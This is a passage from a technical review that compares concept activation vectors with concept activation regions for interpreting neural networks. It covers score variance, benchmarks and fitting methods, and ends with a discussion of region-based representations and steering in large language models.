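The paper doesn't correlate the two scores with each other, but its published figures limit what that correlation can be. If two scores have correlations a and b with the same third quantity, their correlation with each other must lie between ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). The last column gives this range, allowing for rounding. For digits and heartbeats, the two scores are clearly related but far from interchangeable. For birds, they could be anywhere from almost unrelated to quite similar.

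In some of the individual disagreements, TCAV's scores look wrong. They linked American crows with yellow wings and failed to link the digit 2 with curvature. For abnormal heartbeats, TCAR's scores reflected the rarity of fusion beats, while TCAV's did not. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the networks had learned the concepts as intended, even though the TCAV scores suggest otherwise.

### Presence and sensitivity

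A benchmark made of true shares favours TCAR by design. For the digits, the true shares are all 0 or 1, because the researchers assigned concepts by digit. The same seems to hold for the birds, because the standard way of preparing their labels, described in *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022), uses a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes. When a whole class has the same label, the distance between its TCAR score and the true share is exactly the concept classifier's error rate on that class. The high correlations therefore mostly show again that the classifiers are accurate.

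Suppose 90 out of 100 photographs of cows show grass, and the cow output ignores grass completely. With a perfect concept classifier, the TCAR score is 0.90. Every sensitivity is zero, so the TCAV score is 0. In practice the CAV would be slightly off, so the signs of the sensitivities would depend on chance and the score would average around 0.5 over repeated fits. On the benchmark, TCAR would have no error and TCAV would be off by 0.4 or more. But it would be a mistake to read the 0.90 as evidence that grass affects the cow output.

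The heartbeat result shows that TCAV can be right about every pair of beat type and class and still do badly. Each abnormal type of beat should raise the probability of "abnormal" and lower that of "normal", so the ideal TCAV scores are 1 for the four abnormal pairs and 0 for the four normal ones. In the public test set, about 43% of abnormal beats are of the unknown type, 38% premature ventricular, 15% supraventricular and 4% fusion. These shares, together with four zeros for the normal class, have a correlation of 0.74 with the ideal TCAV scores, the same as the published figure.

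The yellow-winged crow may also have an innocent explanation. Only a linear step separates the last hidden layer from the logits. If the class output is a probability, as in the paper's definition, the sensitivity at that layer is

S(x) = p_k × (w · a_k − Σ p_j w · a_j)

Here p_j is the predicted probability of class j, a_j is the list of weights that produces its logit, and the sum runs over all classes. The sign is positive if a step along the CAV raises the logit of class k by more than the average change across all classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities. For example, suppose that crow and raven are the only classes with substantial probability for a photograph of a crow. If a step towards yellow wings lowers the crow logit by 1 and the raven logit by 2, crow becomes more probable. Similarly, a step towards curvature could make the digit 2 less probable if 8 is the network's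 next most probable class.

TCAV can also be wrong about sensitivity. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, independently of their orientation. The network was 100% accurate on test images, but its layers still encoded colour, and the TCAV scores for colour were significant at two of the three layers. The network was less sensitive to colour than to orientation, but the score uses only the signs of the sensitivities, not their sizes. Schnoor and colleagues add that counting only signs can make the score vary a lot.

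Schrouff and colleagues replaced the count with an average that accounts for size. In one version, they subtract some of the concept from the activation and record how much the class output falls. With their measure, colour was no longer significant.

A sensitivity score can help show which of two concepts a network relies on when both are present. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. In one network's training data the captions were always right, and in the others some were random words. To test what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, accuracy stayed high and so did the TCAV score for the image. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. Where the captions were always right, every picture of a cab contained both the cab and the word, so if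 the layer encoded both, a presence score couldn't have shown which one the network relied on.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two kinds of score can coincide at the last layer, under strict conditions. The proof scales all activations to length one, measures a concept's presence by the dot product of the activation and the CAV, and averages the sensitivities instead of counting their signs. For the two averages to differ by less than 0.1, the network must assign the class only to activations within about 3° of the class's own weights. The activation of every member of the class is then nearly equal to those weights, so its dot product with the CAV is nearly equal to the sensitivity. The proof gives no such guarantee for a class whose members vary more.

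Which score is better depends on the question. Presence is useful for finding out which classes share a concept and what information a layer carries, such as whether a hiring model's activations reveal an applicant's sex. The doctor who wanted a retinal model to give less weight to one kind of aneurysm needed the sensitivity score, because that aneurysm might be present in many images without affecting the grade.

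Problems arise when an analyst uses one score to answer the question meant for the other. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) used TCAV scores to detect whether networks had learned certain concepts. It warns that these scores can understate what a network has learned, even when the linear classifiers used to compute them do well on new data.

### Separating the boundary from the score

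The shape of the boundary and the kind of score are separate choices, which gives four combinations:

| | Presence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Flat boundary | share of the class on the concept's side of the boundary | TCAV score |
| Curved boundary | TCAR score | share of the class for which a small step towards higher concept density raises the output |

The published comparison covers only the TCAV and TCAR scores, which differ in both the boundary they use and how they are calculated. It therefore can't show whether their disagreement comes from the boundary or from the calculation.

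The flat presence score would be easy to add, because the linear classifier behind a CAV already labels every example. It would probably do well on the birds. On ResNet-50, the flat classifiers were only 2 percentage points less accurate than the curved ones. If accuracy on the balanced test sets carries over to whole classes, a flat presence score should be about 2 percentage points further from the true shares on average. That difference is too small to explain a drop in correlation from 0.86 to 0.52, although those correlations come from Inception-V3, where the gap in accuracy was larger. The shape of the boundary could matter more for the digits, since a flat boundary may fail in a layer of five neurons.

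Crabbé and van der Schaar used a flat presence score themselves in their prostate cancer study. They trained a network on the records of 171,942 men to predict which patients would die of the disease. Its inputs included age, a blood test, tumour stage and two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tissue looks. Doctors combine the Gleason scores into a grade from 1 to 5, which was not among the inputs. The researchers fitted a region with a linear kernel for each grade, using 250 patients with that grade and 250 without it.

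The TCAR scores associated higher grades with death, and feature importance showed that the regions depended mainly on the Gleason scores. The researchers conclude that the network had discovered the grading system. The classifiers' accuracy shows that the layer encodes the grades, but the grades are a simple function of two of the inputs, and a layer of 100 neurons can easily carry that information. Higher grades are also more common among men who die of the disease, so accurate classifiers would produce the same pattern of TCAR scores even if the output ignored the grades. A TCAV score from the same flat boundaries would have addressed this, but the study doesn't include one.

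The paper defines the last combination, curved sensitivity, by replacing the CAV with the density's gradient, but reports no results for it. In the example with four animals, the replacement corrects the zebras' negative sensitivity to stripes. At the zebra cluster, (−1, −1), the density's gradient is about (−0.12, −0.12), which points in the direction where the zebra output rises fastest. The sensitivity is therefore positive, and the score for zebras changes from 0 to 1.

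The gradient also has a weakness, because density is highest near the known examples. It therefore points towards typical stripes, not necessarily towards more stripes. For an unusual zebra at (−2, −2), the gradient points back towards the cluster, and the sensitivity becomes negative.

A poor TCAV score doesn't necessarily mean that the concept needs a curved boundary, either. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that noise in the activations can turn a linear classifier's weights away from the concept's direction. It describes an alternative, the pattern CAV, which captured the direction better in earlier experiments. The pattern CAV finds the direction differently but still uses a flat model of the concept.

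### Concept Gradient

Bai and colleagues keep the idea of sensitivity but allow any smooth concept classifier. They usually make one by taking the network itself and training some of its layers further to recognise concepts. If c is the resulting concept score, the Concept Gradient for a single concept is

CG(x) = (∇c · ∇l_k) / ‖∇c‖²

CG estimates how much the class output changes for each unit of change in the concept score. With one neuron, this is the chain rule. If a small step raises the output by 6 and the concept score by 2, the output rises by 3 per unit of concept. With many neurons, many different steps change the concept score by the same amount, and some also change unrelated things. The formula uses the shortest such step. If c is linear, CG always has the same sign as the ordinary sensitivity, so counting positive signs gives the same TCAV score.

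Bai and colleagues first tested CG on a made-up problem with a known answer. The concepts were sine functions of two inputs, and the output was 0.36 times the first concept plus 0.23 times the second. The mean squared error of the estimated sensitivities was 0.0036 for CG and between 0.035 and 0.066 for CAVs at three layers. Part of this gap may come from units rather than curvature, because a CAV has length one and its sensitivity therefore measures change per unit of distance in activation space. The correct answers measure change per unit of concept.

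They also tested it on three bird networks, ranking 112 attributes by their importance for each photograph. The table shows the share of the bird's actual attributes that ranked in the top 30. A random ranking would place 27% of them there on average.

| Network | TCAV | Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 73% | 98% |
| ResNet-50 | 61% | 98% |
| VGG16 | 72% | 98% |

(The paper's introduction puts the lead at only 6%, which doesn't fit these figures.)

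This benchmark again measures whether an attribute is present. A bird can have a white breast without the network using it to recognise the species, so a perfect measure of sensitivity might not rank that attribute highly. The result does suggest that a flexible concept model helps, because CG's advantage disappeared at the final layer, the only setting where both methods used a linear model. CG's worst result and CAVs' best result both came at that layer, and they were about equal.

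### Larger steps and altered images

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, made the opposite choice. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), keeps the flat boundary but takes a real step along the CAV instead of an infinitely small one:

s(x) = l_k(g(x) + αw) − l_k(g(x))

The output is the class probability, and the step size α is usually 10. This lets the upper part of the network respond nonlinearly to the concept, although the concept is still a single direction.

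Their benchmark measures sensitivity, unlike the bird tests. They altered each image slightly, recorded how much the network's prediction changed, and checked whether the scores put pairs of images in the same order as those changes. They gave one network images of clothes with added textures, such as spirals and zigzags. The other network detected cancer in images of lymph nodes, and its training images had higher contrast where there was cancer. RCAV ordered 64% of pairs correctly for the textures and 92% for the contrast, while TCAV ordered 53% and 45% correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

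At the three other layers Pfau and colleagues tested, TCAV did better than in the contrast result, ordering 68–70% of pairs correctly compared with RCAV's 83–91%. RCAV was still clearly better, but its larger step may not be the main reason. With a step of only 0.1, RCAV ordered 81% of pairs correctly at the layer where TCAV ordered 45%. The average change in probability also grew in proportion to the step between 0.1 and 10, so the network's average response was almost linear. A more likely reason is that Pfau and colleagues scored TCAV by the cosine similarity between the CAV and the gradient, which ignores the gradient's length, and that length is needed to tell a strong response from a weak one.

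They also used the altered images to test directly whether one direction can represent a concept. For each image, they took the difference between its activations before and after the change, then calculated how well a single direction could reproduce all these differences. By their measure, the best direction captured 24–44% for the textures, depending on the layer, and 37–84% for contrast. They attribute RCAV's weaker results on textures to this poorer fit. A curved concept model might do better on textures, but neither this study nor the one on Concept Gradient tested CARs.

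### Saliency maps for concepts

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared their saliency maps for concepts with ordinary saliency maps for the input's true class, using Integrated Gradients for both. The correlations were below 0.25 in absolute value on all three datasets, so the concept maps differ substantially from the class maps.

Maps for different concepts were mostly uncorrelated, except when the concepts themselves were related. The correlation was 0.71 for "loop" and "curvature", which both involve curved strokes, and strongly negative for striped and solid back patterns, which exclude each other. These checks show that the maps are specific to a concept, but not that they highlight the right pixels. Some maps for breast colour highlighted pixels outside the bird's breast.

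CAVs can produce concept maps too, but there seems to be no published comparison between CAV-based and CAR-based maps. One could apply Integrated Gradients to w · g(x) and to the concept density for the same pictures, then correlate the resulting maps. Including a density with a linear kernel would help. That density is the dot product of the activation with the difference between the average positive and negative activations, so its map is the same as that of a CAV computed by subtracting those averages. Any difference between that map and the one from an RBF density would come from the kernel alone.

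## How much each method varies when it is refitted

A disagreement between a CAV and a CAR is evidence of a difference between the methods only if it is larger than the disagreement between two fits of the same method.

The random negatives, the fitting procedure, the concept pictures and the network itself can all change from one fit to the next. Both CAVs and CARs have been refitted with different random negatives.

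### New random negatives

Wenkmann and Garreau fitted 50 CAVs for each number N of random negative examples, from 10 to 300, drawing new negatives for each CAV. They repeated the whole procedure ten times. They did this for networks that process images, text, census records, and images together with text. They measured variability as the sum of the variances of the CAV's entries.

In theory, this variance should fall as 1/N. The simplest case is a CAV that subtracts the average negative activation from the average positive one. The positive examples stay the same, so all the variation comes from the average of N random activations, which has 1/N the variance of a single activation. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that logistic regression follows the same law for large N, if the random activations lie on all sides of the concept's average and the fitted vector converges as N grows. Ten times as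 many negatives then cut the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. The variance of a given input's sensitivity also falls as 1/N, because the gradient at that input is fixed.

For CARs, they prove an upper limit. A curved boundary is flat in the larger space that the kernel implies, so a CAR also has a perpendicular vector there. With an RBF kernel, replacing one of the N negatives moves this vector by at most 2/(λN), where λ is the strength of the penalty on long vectors. Adding up the effects of all N negatives gives

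variance of the CAR's vector ≤ ½ × N × (2/(λN))² = 2/(λ²N)

The proof assumes that the positive and negative sets carry equal weight in the fit.

Wenkmann and Garreau also fitted curves to the measured variances. For stripes, zigzags and dots in two layers of ResNet-50, these curves imply the following reductions in variance when the number of random examples, N, increases from 10 to 300. If variance were exactly proportional to 1/N, the reduction would be 97%.

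| Method | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| CAV, difference of averages | 95% | 97% |
| CAV, logistic regression | 86% | 87% |
| CAV, support vector machine by gradient descent | 37% | 27% |
| CAR | 90% | 90% |

The support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code, stands out because an analyst who uses it can't count on extra negatives to stabilise the vector. The gradient descent used to fit it, which Crabbé and van der Schaar also used, may add randomness of its own, or 300 examples may be too few for the law to apply.

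### Why TCAV scores can stay noisy

A stable CAV doesn't guarantee a stable TCAV score, because the score counts signs. In the α-TCAV paper, Schnoor and colleagues model the estimated sensitivity of one input as its true value μ plus bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of σ/√N. The estimate is then positive with probability

p = Φ(√N × μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If μ is 5% of σ, the estimate is positive 69% of the time with 100 examples, 84% with 400 and 99% with 2,500. But if μ is zero, it is positive half the time however large N is. The estimates move closer to zero, but they still fall on either side of it.

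All the zebras share one CAV. If their gradients are similar and the concept is neutral, a tiny change in the CAV's direction can flip all their signs together, so the score jumps between near 0 and near 1. If each sign were an independent coin flip, the score for 50 zebras would vary much less, with a standard deviation of only 0.07.

In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant or levelled off after an initial fall. In one layer of a BERT network that classifies film reviews, their fitted curve implies a standard deviation of 0.24 with 10 random examples and still 0.15 with 300. A single score of 0.65 in that layer could easily have been 0.5 or 0.8.

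They recommend dividing the random examples into batches, fitting a CAV to each and averaging the scores. With s independent batches, the variance of the average falls as 1/s. They confirmed the improvement by dividing 2,000 random examples into more and more batches.

Schnoor and colleagues instead advise fitting one CAV to all the examples. Averaging scores over smaller batches gives a steadier result, but smaller batches also give noisier CAVs, which pull the average towards 0.5. Suppose a CAV fitted to all the examples would give a zebra a positive sensitivity 98% of the time. In their model, a CAV fitted to a fifth of the examples would do so only 81% of the time, and one fitted to a twenty-fifth only 66% of the time.

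Their own score keeps the single CAV but, instead of counting signs, divides each sensitivity by its standard error and applies the standard normal cumulative distribution function, Φ. A sensitivity two standard errors above zero counts as 0.98, one at zero as 0.5, and one a standard error below zero as 0.16. If the model holds and nothing is known about μ beforehand, these values are the probabilities that the true sensitivity is positive.

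One study tested several scores on ten attributes and ten species of birds, with 250 redraws per setting. Ordinary TCAV always varied the most, although its variance fell as the samples grew. The smoothed scores ranked the concepts almost exactly as the ordinary and averaged TCAV scores did, so the choice of score affects the values more than the ranking.

The values of TCAV scores matter when comparing them with CARs. An averaged TCAV score of 0.66 could mean that a concept raises the output for two thirds of the class, or that it raises the output for nearly all of the class but small batches lowered the score.

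### TCAV and TCAR scores under the same test

Wenkmann and Garreau also recorded how much TCAR scores vary when the negatives change. Unlike the vectors, the scores of the two methods share a scale from 0 to 1. One of their networks predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, with "female" and "male" as the concepts. Their curves imply these standard deviations at 300 random examples:

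| Layer | Concept | TCAV score, support vector machine | TCAR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | female | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Input layer | male | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| First hidden layer | female | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| First hidden layer | male | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The TCAR scores vary far less here, probably because the two scores have different borderline cases. A TCAR score changes when examples near the edge of the region switch sides, and there may be few of those. The borderline cases for TCAV are examples whose output barely depends on the concept, and these can make up a whole class.

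The advantage is smaller for images and depends on the number of random negative examples. In the earlier ResNet-50 layer, the TCAR score had a standard deviation of 0.14 with 10 negatives, about twice that of the TCAV score. With 300 negatives, the TCAR score's standard deviation was 0.03, while the TCAV score's was 0.06 when the CAV was computed with a support vector machine and 0.02 when it was computed as a difference of averages. At least some of the variation in TCAV scores therefore comes from how the analyst computes the CAV.

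A score that varies little between refits can still be inaccurate. For example, a region so large that it included every example of a class would give a TCAR score of exactly 1 after every refit.

### Different fitting procedures

In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of computing a CAV, a support vector machine and their own method, FastCAV. FastCAV takes the vector from the average of all the activations to the average of the concept's activations, without fitting a classifier. It was about 46 times faster on average than the support vector machine. For each of 48 visual patterns, they used 60 concept pictures and drew 30 different sets of 60 random pictures. The table gives cosine similarities averaged over concepts and layers.

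| Network | Two SVM-based CAVs | Two FastCAVs | SVM-based CAV and FastCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| EVA-G/14 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

(SVM stands for support vector machine.)

Oddly, an SVM-based CAV resembles a FastCAV much more than it resembles another SVM-based CAV. This is possible only if the last column compares vectors fitted to the same random pictures. For vectors from independent draws, the average similarity between two methods can't exceed

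√(average similarity within the first method × average similarity within the second)

For Inception-v3, that limit is √(0.34 × 0.80) = 0.52, far below the reported 0.90.

Refitting the support vector machine with different random pictures turned its vector by 63–77°, more than the roughly 26–36° that came from changing the method on the same pictures. Someone who fitted each method to a different set of random pictures would have found a large disagreement and might have attributed it to the change of method.

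The two methods are similar because a support vector machine's vector comes close to a plain difference of averages when almost every example counts. The vector is a weighted sum of positive activations minus a weighted sum of negative ones, and only the support vectors, the examples that affect the boundary, get any weight. In the late layers that Schmalwasser and colleagues checked, 52–88% of the concept pictures and 79–100% of the random ones were support vectors.

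Some other procedures give exactly or nearly the same direction as the difference of averages. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, FastCAV is exactly half the difference of averages, so the two vectors are identical once scaled to length one. Ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares and penalises large weights, approaches the same direction as the penalty grows, because a strong penalty outweighs the correlations between neurons that the regression would use under a weaker one.

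Accuracy barely reflects this variation. The average accuracies of FastCAV and the support vector machine (SVM) were within 3 percentage points of each other in every network. In a late layer of ResNet-50, CAVs fitted with the SVM were 98% accurate on average, but pairs fitted to different random pictures had an average cosine similarity of only 0.19, an angle of 79°.

These differences need not change the conclusions people draw from repeated fits. For the class "ladybug" in GoogLeNet, both methods gave higher average TCAV scores to "polka-dotted" and "striped" than to "zigzagged", especially in later layers. FastCAV's scores usually varied less.

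### Accurate classifiers that point the wrong way

Two CAVs can also agree closely and both be wrong about the direction of the concept. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Navigating Neural Space* that a classifier can separate the two sets well and still give an inaccurate vector, because it uses anything that helps it separate them, including neurons that have nothing to do with the concept.

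Suppose that stripes raise the first of two neurons by 1 and don't affect the second, while the brightness of a photograph raises both by the same random amount. The concept's true direction is (1, 0). Subtracting the second neuron from the first cancels the brightness and identifies striped pictures perfectly, so a linear classifier will tend to learn the direction (0.71, −0.71), which is 45° away. If the gradient of the zebra output is (1, 2), the true sensitivity to stripes is 1, but the CAV gives 0.71 − 1.41 ≈ −0.71, which has the wrong sign even though the classifier is perfect.

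Their alternative, the pattern CAV, predicts each neuron's activation from the concept label instead of predicting the label from the neurons. With two labels, it equals the difference of averages. In the example, brightness has the same average in both sets, so it cancels and leaves (1, 0). If the striped pictures were brighter on average, the pattern CAV would include brightness too. The method removes noise unrelated to the concept, but not features that tend to accompany the concept.

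Pahde and colleagues measured the true direction using pictures in which they controlled the concept. They stamped dates on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds whose class depends on a single part, such as the beak. The true direction for each picture was the difference between its activations with and without the concept. Pattern CAVs were closer to the true direction than SVM-based CAVs were in all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, although the support vector machines separated the examples better.

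The bird networks have to use the part that defines each class, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern CAVs gave the most extreme scores possible, while CAVs from classifiers gave scores closer to 0.5. In ResNet-18, every method gave the most extreme scores, so a CAV that points in the wrong direction doesn't always make the TCAV score wrong.

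In a further test, the researchers used CAVs to retrain networks that had learned to use a date stamp on some melanoma training images as a shortcut. They penalised sensitivity in the CAV's direction, then tested the networks on images that all had the stamp. VGG16's accuracy rose from 28% to 36% with an SVM-based CAV and to 69% with a pattern CAV. ResNet-50 improved by nearly the same amount with both, from 51% to 68% with the SVM-based CAV and 71% with the pattern CAV. The choice of direction clearly matters in some networks, but the large difference in VGG16 isn't typical.

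Pahde and colleagues still recommend ordinary classifiers for deciding whether a concept is present in an example. Crabbé and van der Schaar found CARs more accurate at this same task, so their result doesn't show which method gives better sensitivities. One could test the sensitivities of CARs on the same pairs of pictures by comparing the gradient of the concept density with the true direction.

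### Other concept pictures and other networks

Redrawing the negatives leaves the concept pictures unchanged, so it can't reveal problems with them. According to Wenkmann and Garreau's summary, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in 2023 that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different datasets. Tětková and colleagues later found the same with pictures from Wikimedia and Pascal VOC.

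Some of this variation comes from using too few concept examples. When Wenkmann and Garreau used more examples from the same collection, the CAVs and sensitivities generally became more stable, though the TCAV scores improved less regularly. But adding examples from one collection can't remove that collection's peculiarities.

The bird experiment in the α-TCAV paper shows how this can happen within a single dataset. One version of each CAV compared all birds that had an attribute with all birds that lacked it. Because some species have the attribute more often than others, this CAV may partly represent species. The other version compared birds only within a species and then averaged the results. The share of positive sensitivities differed considerably between the two versions. As the samples grew, some scores based on the first version moved slightly further from those based on the second,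 because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

Results can also vary because training the network again from a different random start gives different activations. In a 2026 case study of electrocardiogram networks, the results for three of nine combinations of concept and depth replicated over five trained models, two were inconclusive, and four were unstable in direction. The study covered only one type of data and nine combinations, so it can't establish how common such instability is, but it shows that a result can be specific to one trained network. This matters a great deal for a general claim about what networks of that kind learn, though it may not matter to someone checking a particular model before use.

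### What a comparison should report

A study of CAVs and CARs should report three agreement figures for each concept and layer, all on the same new examples: between two CAVs from different draws, between two CARs from different draws, and between a CAV and a CAR from different draws. The first two limit the third, just as they did for cosine similarities. If A is the share of matching labels, we can rescale it to 2A − 1, and then

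rescaled CAV–CAR agreement ≤ √(rescaled CAV–CAV agreement × rescaled CAR–CAR agreement)

Suppose two CAVs agree on 90% of examples and two CARs on 94%. The rescaled values are 0.80 and 0.88, so the limit is 0.84, which corresponds to 92% agreement. If a CAV and a CAR agree on 91%, switching between the methods changes little more than refitting does, but if they agree on only 80%, the methods differ systematically.

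The study should also report a fourth figure, which compares a CAV and a CAR fitted to the same draw. This figure can be higher than the limit because the two classifiers share the quirks of one set of pictures. It is the relevant figure for someone who has a fixed concept set and wants to know whether to switch methods.

Scores should also be averaged over several fits. For "male" in the census network's input layer, the standard deviation is 0.29 for TCAV scores and 0.06 for TCAR scores, so the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.30. A gap of 0.4 could easily be noise. If each method's score were averaged over 20 independent fits, the same gap would be about six standard deviations. The extra fits take longer for CARs, because the time per fit grows with the square of the number of random examples, while for CAVs it grows linearly.

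Each refit should use a new sample of both the concept pictures and the negatives, drawn from more than one collection if possible. Otherwise the refits will make both methods look more reliable than they are.

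## Directions and regions in large language models

Most of the evidence comes from image networks. Tětková and colleagues report results for BERT and RoBERTa, but there seem to be no other published measurements of how often CAVs and CARs agree in a language model. Researchers who study large language models have asked related questions in other terms, and most of them assume that directions are enough to represent concepts.

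That assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split it into the claims that every concept lies along a single line in activation space and that each activation is a sum of a few such concepts. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give the hypothesis some theoretical support in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, where they show that, in a simplified model of language, training a network to predict the next word favours linear representations.

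A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts in which it has the largest weight.

### Regions without labels

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, replaced the dictionary with regions. They used a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s, which describes an activation as

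activation = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, z is a list of ten numbers, and Wₖ turns those numbers into a shift away from the centre. Each region is a Gaussian cloud, densest in the middle and stretched along ten directions of its own. The model assigns a new activation to the region that most probably produced it. Because the clouds have different shapes, the boundaries between them are generally curved.

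The researchers trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations per MFA. One region in Llama covers genres of fiction, and its local directions separate fantasy from detective stories. Another covers the word "National", with local directions that separate sports leagues from government committees.

Unlike a CAR, an MFA uses no concept labels. It divides the space according to where activations cluster, and an analyst has to work out afterwards what each region represents. The concept the analyst cares about may have no region of its own, or several.

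Broad concepts often seem to span several regions. "Emotions", for example, covers neighbouring regions for narrower topics such as happiness and surprise. Shafran and colleagues had a language model compare 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. In 61% of cases at least one neighbour shared the region's theme, in 36% at least two did, and in 20% all three did. A comparison with randomly chosen regions would show how much of this similarity is due to the regions being close together. A CAR could cover all the emotion regions, while a CAV could do so only if no other concepts lay between them, as with the striped animals.

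An MFA describes an activation in two parts, the region and the position within it. By the researchers' measure, 96% of this description was interpretable on average, compared with 29% for SAEs. However, the two were judged differently, with people assessing the positions within regions and a language model assessing the SAE features from ready-made descriptions. The simpler description also loses detail. SAEs rebuilt the activations more accurately than the 8,000-region MFAs in three of the four layers.

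### Does the model use the regions?

Shafran and colleagues tested this by replacing part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt. If a method has found the part that encodes which continent a city is in, replacing that part should change the model's answer about the continent. Three tasks were about geography, and a fourth was about the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Masking uses labels to select which parts of the activation to replace, and DAS (distributed alignment search) uses labels to learn the best subspace.

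| Model | Task | SAE | MFA | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma | Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma | Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma | Multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama | Continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama | Language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama | Country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
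| Llama | Multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beat SAEs on all eight tasks, and it beat masking, a strong supervised baseline, on five. But for these tests the researchers trained small MFAs, with 25 to 250 regions, on the benchmark's own prompts, while the SAEs were trained on general text. Both methods then used labels to select the relevant parts.

A further experiment makes the five wins over masking weaker evidence for regions. All five are on the geography tasks, where the researchers found that a single factor analyzer, which has only one region, did as well as the MFA. The wins therefore don't depend on dividing the space into regions. The division clearly helps on the multiple-choice tasks, where the single region reached only 35% in both models, but masking and DAS did better than the MFA on those tasks.

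### Moving towards a place

Steering means changing a model's activations as it writes, in order to bring a concept into the text. With a direction, one adds a multiple of the vector to the activation. With a region, Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way to the centre:

new activation = (1 − α) × activation + α × μₖ

They steered with 250 randomly chosen regions or SAE features at a time, had the models continue the words "I think that", and asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the continuations for fluency and presence of the concept. In Gemma, the median score for regions was about twice that for SAE features. In Llama, it was about a third higher, with weaker results at the earlier layer. Regions also beat mean-difference vectors (CAVs computed by subtraction) in most settings. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than regions, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised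 method that trains a direction for both detection and steering.

The regions and the SAE features represented different concepts, so part of the gap may come from easier concepts or better descriptions. A smaller test in one layer of Gemma is more informative. Adding the centre to the activation, as if it were a direction, lowered the average score for regions from 0.24 to 0.12, while SAE features scored about 0.20 in the same layer. The advantage of regions there came from treating the centre as a location to move towards. Adding a vector moves every activation the same way, whereas the path to a centre depends on where the activation starts.

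All these results are about performance. Shafran and colleagues didn't check whether a region and a direction for the same concept label texts the same way.

### The days of the week

Engels and colleagues looked for concepts that a single direction can't represent. They count a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. They grouped similar SAE features and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, each in calendar order.

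To test whether models use these circles, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were asked questions such as which day is two days from Monday. In early layers, replacing only the activation's position on the circle changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of 49 weekday questions right, so a model that has a circle can't necessarily calculate with it.

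Even when the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line in the plane of the circle can separate any single day, or any run of neighbouring days such as the weekend, from the rest, though it can't separate Monday and Thursday from the other five. By Cover's formula, a line can produce 44 of the 128 possible labelings of seven such points, including the ones people are most likely to ask about. A CAV and a CAR could therefore agree perfectly about "weekend". But no single vector can represent "one day later", because that step points in a different direction from each day.

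Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them. They measured how the circles affect a model's answers but didn't test how well different concept classifiers agree.

The weekday circle may be closer to a set of regions than to a continuous curve. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's later activations changed little near each day and quickly between days, as expected if the days were seven separate states.

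They also tested whether the gaps between the days encode the time of day. Moving an activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute at most. A step of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. So time of day seems to have its own direction, even though the days look like seven places. When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the activation mostly stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the middle of the circle.

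Weekdays are a favourable case for regions because there are only seven of them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts, such as colour, to future work.

### Flat and curved probes

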